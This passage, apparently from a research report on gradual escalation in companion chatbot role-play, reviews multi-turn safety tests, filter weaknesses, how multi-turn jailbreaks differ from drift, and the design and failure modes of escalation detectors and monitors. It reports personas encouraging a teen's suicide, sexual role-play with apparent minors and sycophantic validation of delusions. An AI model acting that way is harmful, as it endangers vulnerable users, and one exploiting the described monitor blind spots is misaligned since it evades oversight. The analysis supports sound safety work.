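|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are 1.4 points apart on single messages but 30 points apart on whole conversations, so the single-message score is a very poor guide to the conversation score. Even Opus 4.5 fell short ten times as often in conversations as on single messages (14% against 1.4%). Some of that gap probably comes from stricter marking, because in conversations a model also had to ask useful questions, offer help without overdoing it, and avoid refusing too much.

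The 91% is encouraging because a model that joins a bad conversation halfway is in much the same position as the model playing Tomas at turn 100. But in Anthropic's similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic hadn't picked these conversations for their bad replies, so there may often have been little to correct. Anthropic also sees a trade-off with warmth, since it had trained Haiku to push back more and found that this could feel excessive. Most of the lighthouse story contains no self-harm to recognize, only a persona that agrees too easily, so the sycophancy result may be more relevant until quite late.

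Since then, both companies have worked on long conversations, and their newer models do better in their own tests. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described training that teaches the model to connect warning signs from different parts of a conversation. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

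The developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, now also include multi-turn tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal what the user intends, but typically no single message does. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests. Of the two companies' tests, these come closest to covering gradual escalation.

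Anthropic's 2026 cards are more mixed. In the April card, according to an outside summary called *Section 8*, Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, against 64% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's score isn't comparable with the older Opus 4.5's 86%, because Anthropic changed its grading in between. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become somewhat worse at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before every conversation on claude.ai. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well in multi-turn tests as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did better with the claude.ai system prompt than without it.

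A fix in the model developer's system prompt may not help companion users, because a company that builds a persona on someone else's model normally writes its own system prompt.

An outside test from October 2026 also found worse results than the developers' own tests. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Testers talked with it about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating for up to an hour. ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases that called for a crisis referral, according to Safe on Social's *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026), a press release openly critical of OpenAI. OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before parental controls were fully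 active, which might explain missing alerts to parents but not missing referrals. The press release doesn't specify whether the misses came early or late in the sessions.

There is good evidence that models have handled long conversations about self-harm worse than single messages. Short training examples are a plausible cause, and the improvement after OpenAI trained for long conversations fits that explanation. But OpenAI changed other things at the same time, and nobody has published an experiment that trains two copies of a model on the same safety material, one with short examples and one with long ones, and compares them at turn 150.

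### A threshold ignores direction

A per-message filter has a simpler problem. Suppose eight messages in a row have these severities on the 10-point scale:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5

Suppose the messages in a role-play rise in severity from 1 to 5. A filter that blocks at 6 lets all of them through. It would give the same result if the same messages came in reverse order and the story were calming down. This is true by definition, because a per-message filter judges each message without reference to the others.

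But the filter may not need to detect the direction. If the series continues in the same way, the ninth message is a 5 and the tenth is a 6, which the filter blocks. On this view a well-chosen limit is enough, because it stops the story when the content becomes unacceptable, however it got there. And if a 5 is fine when a user asks for it in her first message, it's not obvious why it should be a problem when another user reaches it in her eighth.

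This is a good objection, and for some content I think it has to be right → 

a graphic scene between consenting adults, for example, is no worse for having arrived slowly. It works less well where the harm comes from repetition. A story that climbs to 5 and stays there for two hundred messages never reaches the limit, while a single message at 6 in an otherwise cheerful story does. Replika's remark to a withdrawn simulated user that they didn't need anyone else is mild on its own, but hearing it every evening for a month might not be.

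Blocking a message also doesn't change the story around it. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a Character.AI test that appears in the company's bankruptcy filings. A researcher posed as a 12-year-old, and a persona that claimed to be 21 took part in a sexual exchange. After the service filtered one message, the persona tried to move the supposed child to a "private" chat. This is one case, described by a commentator with a low opinion of the industry, but it fits how these products work. If the filter removes a line but leaves the rest of the context, the model writes its next reply from nearly the same scene.

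Lowering the limit would catch more but also raise more false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a million messages, it would find 450 of the 500 and raise 9,995 false alarms, about 22 for every real case. False alarms would probably be much more common on a role-play service, where many stories involve villains and battles.

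Filters also make scoring errors. OpenAI said in its August 2025 statement that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated how severe the content was. Better scoring would fix these errors even if the filter ignored the direction of the conversation.

In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) tested some existing classifiers on DiaSafety, a collection of dialogues where the harm mostly depends on context. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful dialogue higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter, scored 0.59, and HateBERT, which looks for abusive language, scored 0.51. Park and colleagues were promoting their own detector, and HateBERT was never meant for this task. Still, the results suggest that harm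 without harmful vocabulary is hard for this type of filter to detect, though the study didn't test escalation over a hundred turns.

In at least two cases, though, automated tools seem to have flagged many messages. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reviewed more than a million words between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in that conversation. Neither case was a companion role-play. But if single-message tools can raise hundreds of flags in one person's chats, some apparent failures of detection are failures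 by a company to count its flags or act on them.

### Plot or disclosure

At turn 110 of the lighthouse story, the woman writes that nobody is going to look for her anyway. The line is unremarkable as dialogue, but it calls for a different reply if she means it about her own life. A filter that scores only the words has to give them the same score either way.

Better calibration can't solve this. Suppose one in fifty users who write such a line in a role-play means it about themselves. A filter that sees only the line can interrupt all fifty or none. To do better, it would need information from outside the message, such as the woman's remark at turn 20 that she dreads going home.

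The exchanges between Sewell Setzer III and a Character.AI persona, made public in court filings, show how serious the ambiguity can be. Setzer was the 14-year-old whose family brought the wrongful-death suit, and the persona was modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Park and colleagues call what happened "implicit escalation". The persona answered the boy's depressive thoughts with affection, as part of a romance. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it lovingly urged him to. It did not use hateful language or give direct instructions for self-harm, which they believe would have triggered standard filters.

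The line can be read as a romantic reunion. Park and colleagues read it as encouragement to die, and it's hard to read it any other way now that we know he did. A filter would have had to judge it before he died. Character.AI argued in its legal defense that nobody mentioned suicide in that conversation, which also explains fairly well why a per-message filter would have let the conversation continue.

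More context helps, but it won't always resolve the ambiguity. Clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the replies rather than the users' intentions, and they could see more than one message. In role-play, the user may not know how much of herself is in the character, so there may be no correct answer for a classifier to find.

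The persona's messages can be ambiguous too. Park and colleagues point out that a sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" could be good support or could deepen the despair, and that their own detector might flag it in either case. A filter that blocked all such sentences would make the persona colder with the people who most need a kind reply.

One way around the problem is to respond without deciding whether the user is writing fiction. Anthropic's classifier on claude.ai flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as real disclosures, and the site then shows a banner with helplines. This only works because a novelist can easily ignore a banner. The same flag wouldn't justify ending the story or refusing to continue it.

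The ambiguity of fiction is the hardest of the four problems to fix. Developers can lengthen training examples and run filters on more of the conversation, but some lines will still be part of the story when one user writes them and a disclosure about real life when another does.

### Tests with the same gap

A company could discover all of this before release by testing long role-plays, but most large safety tests use single questions because they are cheap and easy to repeat and score.

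*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, NDSS) is the largest test of character services so far. It covered 16 popular services, including Character.AI and JanitorAI, but not single-companion apps like Replika. On each service, the researchers tested the 100 most popular characters and 100 others chosen at random. They divided 5,000 questions among the characters in each group, 50 per character. The questions came from an existing safety benchmark with 16 categories, such as fraud, illegal activities and adult content.

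Wei and colleagues opened a new chat for every question and asked it twice, since some characters start with a fixed reply. Another model rated the combined answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as unsafe. On average, the characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The services ranged from just under 39% for LoveScape to about 80% for Joyland, while every ordinary model stayed below 25%.

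These rates don't estimate how often characters fail in normal use. Wei and colleagues chose the benchmark's harder, "attack enhanced" questions, and few people ask a role-play character for help with fraud. They also acknowledge that a villain who answers like a villain may be doing what the user wanted. Still, both groups got the same questions, and the difference between them is very large. Characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content also failed on an average of 46% of the questions in that category.

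The popular characters were less safe than the random ones on 13 of the 16 services, and the difference was statistically significant on 8 of them. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give companies a reason not to adopt such measures.

But a test that starts a new chat for each question can't show whether anything escalates. Two services could both score 40% and then behave in opposite ways as the chat continues. One character might return to a harmless scene while the other escalates. The questions also ask for forbidden material outright, which users in a gradual escalation don't do at the start. And none of the 16 categories is named for suicide or self-harm, the outcome that matters most in the cases above. Wei and colleagues name multi-round tests as a next step.

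The result also weakens the idea that short training examples are to blame, which assumes that a model is safe on single messages and becomes less safe later. If a character gives unsafe answers to most direct questions in its first exchange, a long conversation can't make it much less safe. The Nomi companion that recommended suicide methods within six prompts fits this pattern better than it fits any explanation based on long conversations. Some of these services may just need the single-message safeguards that the big general assistants already have.

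For the general assistants, the gap comes from missing tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes two tests that the company didn't have when it released the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model. One covers unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot, and the other covers signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. When OpenAI later ran them on the August version, it gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of cases on the first test and 27.3% on the second. It had scored between 92.6% and 96.7% on tests with known jailbreaks. An updated version from October reached 97.6% and 92.6% on the two new tests.

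The scores are low partly because OpenAI built the tests around cases where its existing models were doing badly. Even so, a company that looked only at the jailbreak scores in August would have had no reason to worry about users becoming attached to the chatbot.

Multi-turn tests close only part of this gap, because of the users they simulate. In the tests for Claude Opus 5, the simulated user tries to steer the model step by step toward a harmful outcome. In OpenAI's long conversations from October 2025, the user asks for self-harm instructions. A model could do well on both by learning to recognize people who want something forbidden. That may not help with the woman in the lighthouse story, who wants a scene with a storm. The tests in the Astra card are closer to her case, but OpenAI doesn't describe them as role-plays. Anthropic ran its single-message and multi-turn tests of Opus 4.5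 without a system prompt, so the model had no persona to play.

### Which part failed?

When a role-play ends badly, the model, the filter or the test may have failed, and a company with the full log could find out which ones did.

To check the model, the developer could resend the message from turn 110 without the history. If the model responds with concern, the long context caused the earlier failure, and the model needs training on long role-plays in which it plays a persona. If it agrees again that nobody will look for her, either the problem was there from the start or the message is too ambiguous to judge alone. Testing a few clearer messages would help distinguish these two explanations. A model that fails on those needs better basic safety training before it is trained on long role-plays.

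People could check the filter by scoring every message in the log by hand. If some messages were above the limit and still got through, the filter needs better calibration. If every message was below the limit, no calibration will help, and the company needs a way to assess the conversation as a whole. If the filter raised flags and nobody responded, the filter worked and the company has to change how it responds to flags.

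The test failed if it included no conversations like this one. To fix it, the company would need to add long conversations between a persona and a simulated user who isn't after anything forbidden, and score each one at several points. This wouldn't protect anyone directly, but without it the company can't tell whether its other fixes have worked. For example, a stricter filter might remove Tomas's worst lines and improve the scores while the model kept writing from the same story.

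## How does it differ from a deliberate multi-turn jailbreak?

In a deliberate multi-turn jailbreak, the user has picked a forbidden output beforehand. The individual turns can look much like those in gradual escalation, but the two differ in ways that affect how to stop them.

| | Deliberate multi-turn jailbreak | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a target at the start? | Yes, the user has chosen it | No |
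| Who adds the steps? | Mainly the user | The user and the persona |
| Where is the harm? | In what the user obtains | In the content and its effect on the user |
| Who gets hurt? | Mostly other people | Mostly the user |
| What traces does the text leave? | Requests that close in on one forbidden thing | A story or relationship that darkens, with few requests |
| Which defense fits? | Recognizing the goal and refusing it | Noticing the direction and changing the course of the story |

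Whether a user has a target affects how they respond when the model changes the subject. If Tomas gives back the oars at turn 80, a woman who only wanted a good scene may well row home. A user who was using him to get something forbidden has gained nothing and will probably try again. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) simulates adversarial users who are instructed to persist and to change tactics after a deflection.

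A jailbreak is usually harmful because it gives the user something they can use outside the conversation. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) required malicious scenarios to give the user something that works, such as code or a plan aimed at a particular target, and not just general background. The lighthouse story contains nothing like this, since nobody can use Tomas's agreement that no one will come looking. According to Deng and colleagues, companion role-play can threaten the user's emotional stability and their resistance to being drawn into risky behavior.

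This limits what a late refusal can achieve. Refusing the last request of a jailbreak may keep the user from getting what they came for, but a refusal at turn 150 of the lighthouse story comes after the woman has already spent forty turns with a man who agrees that nobody will look for her. The two kinds can overlap, though. A user who sets out to get self-harm instructions has a target and is also the person in danger.

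The transcripts differ too. *TRACE* (2026) contains a rubric for judging whole conversations, in which a model makes the best case for a hostile reading and for an innocent one, then rates the innocent one from 1 to 10. The rating depends partly on whether a reasonable person with the stated purpose would ask these questions in this order. The lighthouse story should score close to 10, because people who want a moody story write like that. The companion's side may look just as innocent. When Juneja and Lomidze ran an emotion classifier on Replika's replies to their high-risk simulated users, it labeled 39.8% as curious, 20.7% as caring, and hardly any as disapproving.

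### Three sources of bad behavior

In the case studies that accompany their Assistant Axis measurements, Lu and colleagues found three common sources of bad behavior: a single jailbreak prompt, a user who slowly escalates over a long conversation, and a conversation that goes wrong by itself because of its content. They worry most about the third, because those users encounter unsafe behavior without looking for it.

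The category of slow escalation by the user covers people with very different aims, including a patient jailbreaker and a lonely man who keeps raising the stakes of a romance without knowing where it's going. Lu and colleagues studied general assistants, so their list has no separate category for a companion character that pushes the story along. When Tomas hides the oars, the escalation comes from a persona that one person wrote and that runs on a model chosen by a company.

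### Hard cases

An adult who slowly tests a companion's limits out of curiosity, as Al Nowatzki did with Erin, has a goal but couldn't describe it in advance. For some people this is a hobby. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), who collected more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chats from Reddit for *Illusions of Intimacy*, note that a chatbot's transgressions often become entertainment in these communities, which encourages people to test boundaries. Like a jailbreaker, the curious adult is looking for the limit, but he usually has no use for what he finds there, and the persona may supply many of the steps in the escalation.

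A distressed user who pushes the persona to agree with her is harder to classify, because her messages can look more like an attack than his do. She wants a particular answer and asks again when she doesn't get it. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations with the model Qwen, a simulated user kept rejecting its careful answers about whether it was conscious, and mentioned that family members were worried. Eventually Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality.

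A system that looks for repeated pressure toward one goal might well flag that conversation, and rightly so. But it would be wrong to treat the user as an attacker, because the user could obtain only agreement, which was itself the harm. A flat refusal is a good answer to a request for weapon instructions, but it could leave a distressed person feeling rejected.

The ParentsTogether testers who posed as children were looking for failures, but their messages didn't reveal this to the personas and might have been typed by a 13-year-old. The replies are therefore good evidence of how the personas would respond to a child who sent those messages, but much weaker evidence of how often children send them. Real users have reported similar failures. In the Replika reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues analyzed, people who said they were minors described sexual role-play that continued after they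 had told the companion they were underage.

In *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism*, an April 2025 article, Ciriello described giving a Nomi companion an explicit character from the outset and said it encouraged suicide and violence in under 90 minutes. This wasn't gradual escalation, because he was looking for failures and made openly harmful requests.

Nomi's developer called it a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt" and said that all major language models can be jailbroken. The company complained that it had asked for evidence and received none. The article's publisher, The Conversation, replied that it had sent a detailed summary, though not the full transcript. "Jailbreak" isn't a very good description, because Ciriello chose the explicit mode from the app's settings, and it's hard to see what restriction he got around on a service that promised unfiltered chats.

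### Does intent matter?

On one view, the two hardly differ. A model predicts its reply from the context, which includes the user's motives only if the text reveals them. If a jailbreaker and a lonely woman send the same 80 messages and get the same replies, the model assigns the same probabilities to each possible next reply. Both kinds of escalation would then work through the same dependence on context, and one defense could serve for both.

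Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found signs that a model's reply depends on more than how harmful the latest message is. Three open models each talked for about 50 exchanges with a persistent adversarial user, played by another copy of the same model. A safety classifier judged 85% to 100% of the first replies safe, but only 15% to 44% of the last ones. It also rated more of the user's messages safe as the conversations went on. If each reply depended only on how harmful the previous message was, the replies should have become safer too.

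Other explanations are possible. Salmani and Lewis point out that a mild-looking message can still pursue the forbidden goal indirectly. The simulated attacker may also have changed during the conversation. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that a model trained to play an attacker grew more cooperative as the conversation filled with the other model's polite text, and sometimes refused to continue. More importantly, Salmani and Lewis had no comparison group of users without a harmful goal, and the harmless dialogues in *Persistent Personas?* showed no such decline.

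The most direct evidence that one defense could work against both deliberate jailbreaks and gradual escalation comes from activation capping, which keeps a model's activations near its default character. Lu and colleagues found that it reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. It also improved replies in their examples of delusion and social isolation, where the user wasn't seeking forbidden information. But the jailbreaks in the main test were single prompts, so the result doesn't yet cover deliberate attacks spread over many turns.

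People who think intent matters can point to how developers train jailbreak detectors. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes one trained on 98,626 conversations. A conversation counts as a jailbreak if any of the model's replies contains harmful content elicited through adversarial manipulation, and as safe otherwise. By that definition, a role-play in which Tomas encourages suicide without anyone manipulating him counts as safe. The training data also include long, harmless chats that develop gradually, so that the detector learns not to flag them.

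The monitor that Guo and colleagues built has a similar blind spot, which is visible in its training reward. The monitor reads a conversation as it happens and can advise the model to ask about the user's purpose, steer elsewhere or refuse. In training, each conversation has a goal that the researchers have labeled malicious or benign, and the monitor earns

R = 0.5 × (1 − h) + 0.5 × s,

where h is how harmful the conversation turned out to be, from 0 to 1, and s is a score for using interventions well. If the goal is benign, s is 1 when the monitor stays silent and at most 0.3 when it doesn't.

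Suppose a ten-turn role-play with a benign label drifts to a harm score of 0.5. A monitor that never intervenes gets a reward of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If it had intervened once and removed all the harm, s would be 0.27 and the reward would be 0.5 + 0.135 = 0.635. Intervening once gives a higher reward only if the harm score would otherwise have exceeded about 0.73. This reward is a sensible way to avoid bothering ordinary users when the danger comes from malicious ones, but in a companion app it would train the monitor not to intervene in most cases of drift.

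Both sides can be right about the defenses they have in mind. Capping acts on the model, so it doesn't require guessing the user's intent. A detector has to guess whether the user is an attacker, and if it correctly decides that the woman in the lighthouse story isn't one, it will do nothing.

Intent also affects who is responsible. If a user spends an hour working around a company's rules, the company can reasonably say he shares the blame. It has a weaker case when its product proposed half the steps. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) points out that companies can't easily control the course of a role-play after the character's greeting. That is true of any one conversation, but a company still chooses the model and decides how to train it and what the persona may do.

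Users may not see it that way. Kieserman and colleagues cite research in which people's judgments of blame depend on the context, the severity of the content and how much control they think each party had. In gradual escalation, it is hard to tell who had control, even with the full log. The user could have objected to the locked door, the character's creator could have described a less possessive man, and the company could have trained its model not to write characters who lock people in.

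### Comparing the two kinds of user

A direct test would use one model, one persona and one opening scene with two groups of users. One group would try to get a forbidden output, and the other would just want a story. Researchers would score the severity of every message and record whether the user or the model made each escalation. Adversarial users might get worse replies only because they write darker messages, so researchers would also compare the model's replies to equally severe messages at the same point in the conversation. They would also need to measure how each group reacts when the persona changes direction, and how often a proposed defense interrupts stories that would not have become harmful.

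*Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares the same models' answers to the same queries with and without a statement of the user's harmless purpose, and scores every turn. With that statement, the answers became much more useful from the second turn on and only slightly more harmful. Stated intent can therefore change a model's behavior, at least for ordinary questions.

A side experiment by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues is the closest existing comparison of adversarial and other users. They ran 48 scenarios on three models, three times each, with and without instructions that made the simulated user adversarial. The models failed in 39.8% of conversations with the instructions and 35.9% without them. The difference is 3.9 points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 12.0), so the true effect could be zero or fairly large. Reliably detecting a difference that small would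 take about 2,400 conversations of each kind, assuming the conversations were independent.

The failure rate of 35.9% suggests that models can fail often even when the user has no instructions to attack them. But the scenarios were designed to bring out failures, so these weren't ordinary benign users. The conversations also lasted six turns at most, and many of the failures, such as doing a student's work instead of helping them learn, had nothing to do with escalation.

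A better comparison would need realistic benign users. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) found that jailbreak detectors looked better than they were when the harmless examples were artificial. Those examples were 183 chats that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about subjects such as cooking and travel, which almost any detector can distinguish from attacks. For companion role-play, the benign group would have to include people who like villains, jealous lovers and sad endings.

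## How can escalation be detected across a conversation?

A detector in a companion app has to flag the woman in the lighthouse story without flagging people who like villains and sad endings. To tell them apart, it has to track more than the severity of the latest message, including whether the story has become darker than it was at the start, how long it has stayed dark, and whether the user seems to be talking about herself.

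At turn 110 of the lighthouse story, the user writes that nobody is going to look for her. A detector can judge severity from that message alone, but it can see the direction of the story only by comparing the message with the earlier scene with the soup. To measure persistence, it has to count the thirty turns since Tomas hid the oars. The best clue to her real state may be what she said at turn 20 about going home.

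Her real emotional state is the hardest of these to detect. Deng and colleagues point out that emotions are only weakly visible in text and that automatic classifiers track them poorly over time, so they asked participants about their mood.

### A running total

A cumulative sum can detect many small excesses that add up. Engineers have used the method since the 1950s to notice when a process slowly goes out of adjustment. In a chat, the detector keeps a running total S and updates it after each message:

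S = max(0, previous S + severity − 2)

The 2 is the severity that the detector tolerates. Anything above it raises the total and anything below it lowers the total, which never falls under zero, so a long calm stretch can't build up credit. Suppose the alarm sounds when S reaches 5. For the eight messages that a filter with a limit of 6 would let through, the total develops like this:

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
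|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | (alarm already raised) |

The alarm sounds at the seventh message, which has a severity of only 4. The method also detects much slower escalation. If severity rises from zero by 0.05 a turn, the alarm sounds at turn 54, when severity is 2.7.

The detector also raises an alarm for a horror story that stays at 3 throughout. Its total goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which triggers the alarm at the fifth message although nothing has escalated. If the eight messages are reversed, so that the story calms down, the alarm sounds even earlier, at the second message. A cumulative sum with a fixed tolerance therefore measures how high the scores are and how long they stay high, but not whether they are rising.

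One remedy is to set the tolerance from the story's opening, for example at one point above the first message's score. The rising series gives the same result as before, and the horror story never causes an alarm. But a single message is an unreliable basis for judging the rest, and a mafia story that opens at 5 could stay at 6 indefinitely without causing an alarm.

If the baseline keeps updating, the detector misses slow escalation. When scores rise by 0.05 points a turn, each message is only about 0.3 points above the average of the previous ten, so it never exceeds a tolerance of one point. A user who compares each reply only with the last few misses the escalation for the same reason.

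The total also depends on accurate severity scores. If the classifier rates each of the eight messages one point too low, S reaches only 4 by the end and there is no alarm.

Tests on real models suggest that detection settings that work on one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for drops in the quality of models' reasoning, not for harmful content. Its detection rules were developed on GPT-4o mini and did badly when applied unchanged to two other models. Within 33 turns, a cumulative-sum rule caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but it also raised an alarm in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues. A further check found that some of the decline had begun during the turns used as the baseline, which could easily happen in a role-play that darkens early.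 *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked for deliberate attacks and set its baseline from harmless conversations, but its detector, built around a cumulative sum, still wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations.

### Emotion words the model might have used

A running total needs a score for each reply, and ordinary filters are poor at scoring harm without harmful vocabulary. Park and colleagues built their own detector, GAUGE, to look for what they call hidden conversational escalation. It examines the probabilities behind a reply as well as the words in it. Tomas might write "I'm here", for example, when the model also gave a high probability to "alone" or "hopeless". The method has five steps:

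1. Take a list of emotion words from the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a published dictionary of words and the feelings they express.
2. At each point in the reply, look up how likely the model was to write each of those words next. The detector uses the logarithm of the probability and adds up the pieces if a word consists of several tokens.
3. Average these values over the whole reply. The result, *z*, contains one number for each emotion word.
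4. Do this for dialogues that people have already labeled harmful or safe, and build up a reference pattern, *λ*. Each harmful dialogue pulls *λ* toward its own *z*, and each safe one pushes it away.
5. Compare each new reply with the finished pattern by calculating cos(*λ*, *z*), which runs from −1 to 1. A higher value means that the reply looks more like the harmful examples.

The update in step 4 is

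*λ* ← (1 − β)*λ* + α · *y* · *ẑ*,

where *y* is +1 for a harmful dialogue and −1 for a safe one, *ẑ* is *z* scaled to length 1, and α and β control how quickly the pattern learns and forgets. A second score measures how high the emotion words' probabilities are compared with their usual values, so that the detector can also notice a reply that stays in a dark mood without moving further into it. All of this adds only 2% to 3% to the running time, because the model has to calculate the probabilities anyway.

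Park and colleagues tested GAUGE with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the parts of DiaSafety about emotional and mental health. They compared it with three existing classifiers and with a prompt instructing the model to refuse when a conversation became unsafe. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a harmful dialogue above a safe one. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful dialogues that the detector finds).

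| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicBERT | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Safety prompt | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| HateBERT | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| GAUGE, best version | 0.67 | 0.64 |

GAUGE came first on both measures, but its F1 is less impressive than it looks. HateBERT ranks dialogues no better than chance and still gets an F1 of 0.63. A detector that flagged every dialogue would get about the same score if 46% of them were harmful, and judging by the other figures, the real share was probably close to that. GAUGE's AUROC of 0.67 is also too low for practical use. If the scores for safe and harmful dialogues follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would have to flag about three-quarters of the safe dialogues to catch 90% of the harmful ones.

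MinorBench contains only requests that a chatbot should refuse when they come from a child. GAUGE missed 18 of the 299 requests and Llama Guard missed 291, but a detector that flagged everything would have missed none.

GAUGE also tracks probabilities only within a single reply and was not tested on conversations that grow darker over a hundred turns, so it is less of an escalation detector than its description suggests. A running total of its scores could cover a whole conversation, but a companion playing a grieving widower would presumably keep that total high even without escalation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed word list may miss slang and emojis, which teenagers often use.

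### Language models as judges

A language model can judge the whole conversation so far, so it could in principle connect turn 110 with turn 20. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a judge of this kind, which looked for signs that a user was forming a one-sided bond with the chatbot. The judge evaluated each dialogue five times, and the number of votes needed to flag it was adjustable. It sometimes flagged a dialogue at the user's first message. But the test used only 30 dialogues, all written by Claude, and real users probably don't show these signs that early.

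*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested judges on 2,123 excerpts from real companion chats, narrowed from 43,851 that Replika users had posted as screenshots on Reddit. Each excerpt belongs to one of nine categories: sexual behavior, antisocial behavior, physical aggression, verbal aggression, substance abuse, self-harm and suicide, control, manipulation, or no harm. A conversation counts as unsafe if the companion starts something harmful, or if the user starts it and the companion follows, reinforces or escalates it.

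One person labeled the excerpts, and 20 language models then did the same. The models' most common answer agreed moderately well with the person's label, with a kappa of 0.59. The person then revised the labels after seeing the models' answers. Against these final labels, the models' accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to about 86% for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both at 83%. These scores are probably somewhat too high, since the models' answers influenced the labels used to score them.

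Manipulation was the hardest category to detect. None of the 20 models had a precision (the share of applied labels that were correct) above 75%. For self-harm and suicide, 17 of the 20 had a precision below 80%. Sexual behavior and substance abuse were much easier, presumably because they involve more distinctive vocabulary.

The models had just as much trouble with harmless conversations. Mistral Medium 3 labeled 417 of the 465 harmless excerpts as harmful, a false-alarm rate of 90%. The rate was 25% for GPT-4o, the most accurate model overall, and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A small Qwen model had a rate of only 3%, but its overall accuracy was just 53%. In one of the harmless excerpts, a role-play, a man drags the user's character away and the companion's character slips toward the exit. Some models labeled it physical aggression, another example of the horror-story problem.

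The false-alarm rates don't apply directly to everyday chats because of how Ren and colleagues chose the excerpts. At least four of six smaller models had already flagged each excerpt as unsafe, so the harmless ones were unusually easy to mistake for harmful. The selection also left out harm that most of those models had missed. The benchmark may therefore overstate both how often judges raise false alarms and how reliably they detect harm.

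It also can't test whether judges notice escalation. The excerpts average seven messages, and each excerpt has a single label. Nearly half are in the sexual category, which by definition includes both scenes the user enjoyed and advances the user refused. A detector for gradual escalation would have to tell these apart, preferably before the user has to say "stop".

### A conversation with plenty of signals

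Tools that score individual messages would have produced many warning signs in the case of Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. In March 2025, two months before Brooks's three-week spiral, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published classifiers for studying how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being, for example by checking whether it validates their feelings. When Adler later applied some of them to the transcript, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, reports that these figures come from one sample of 200 messages.

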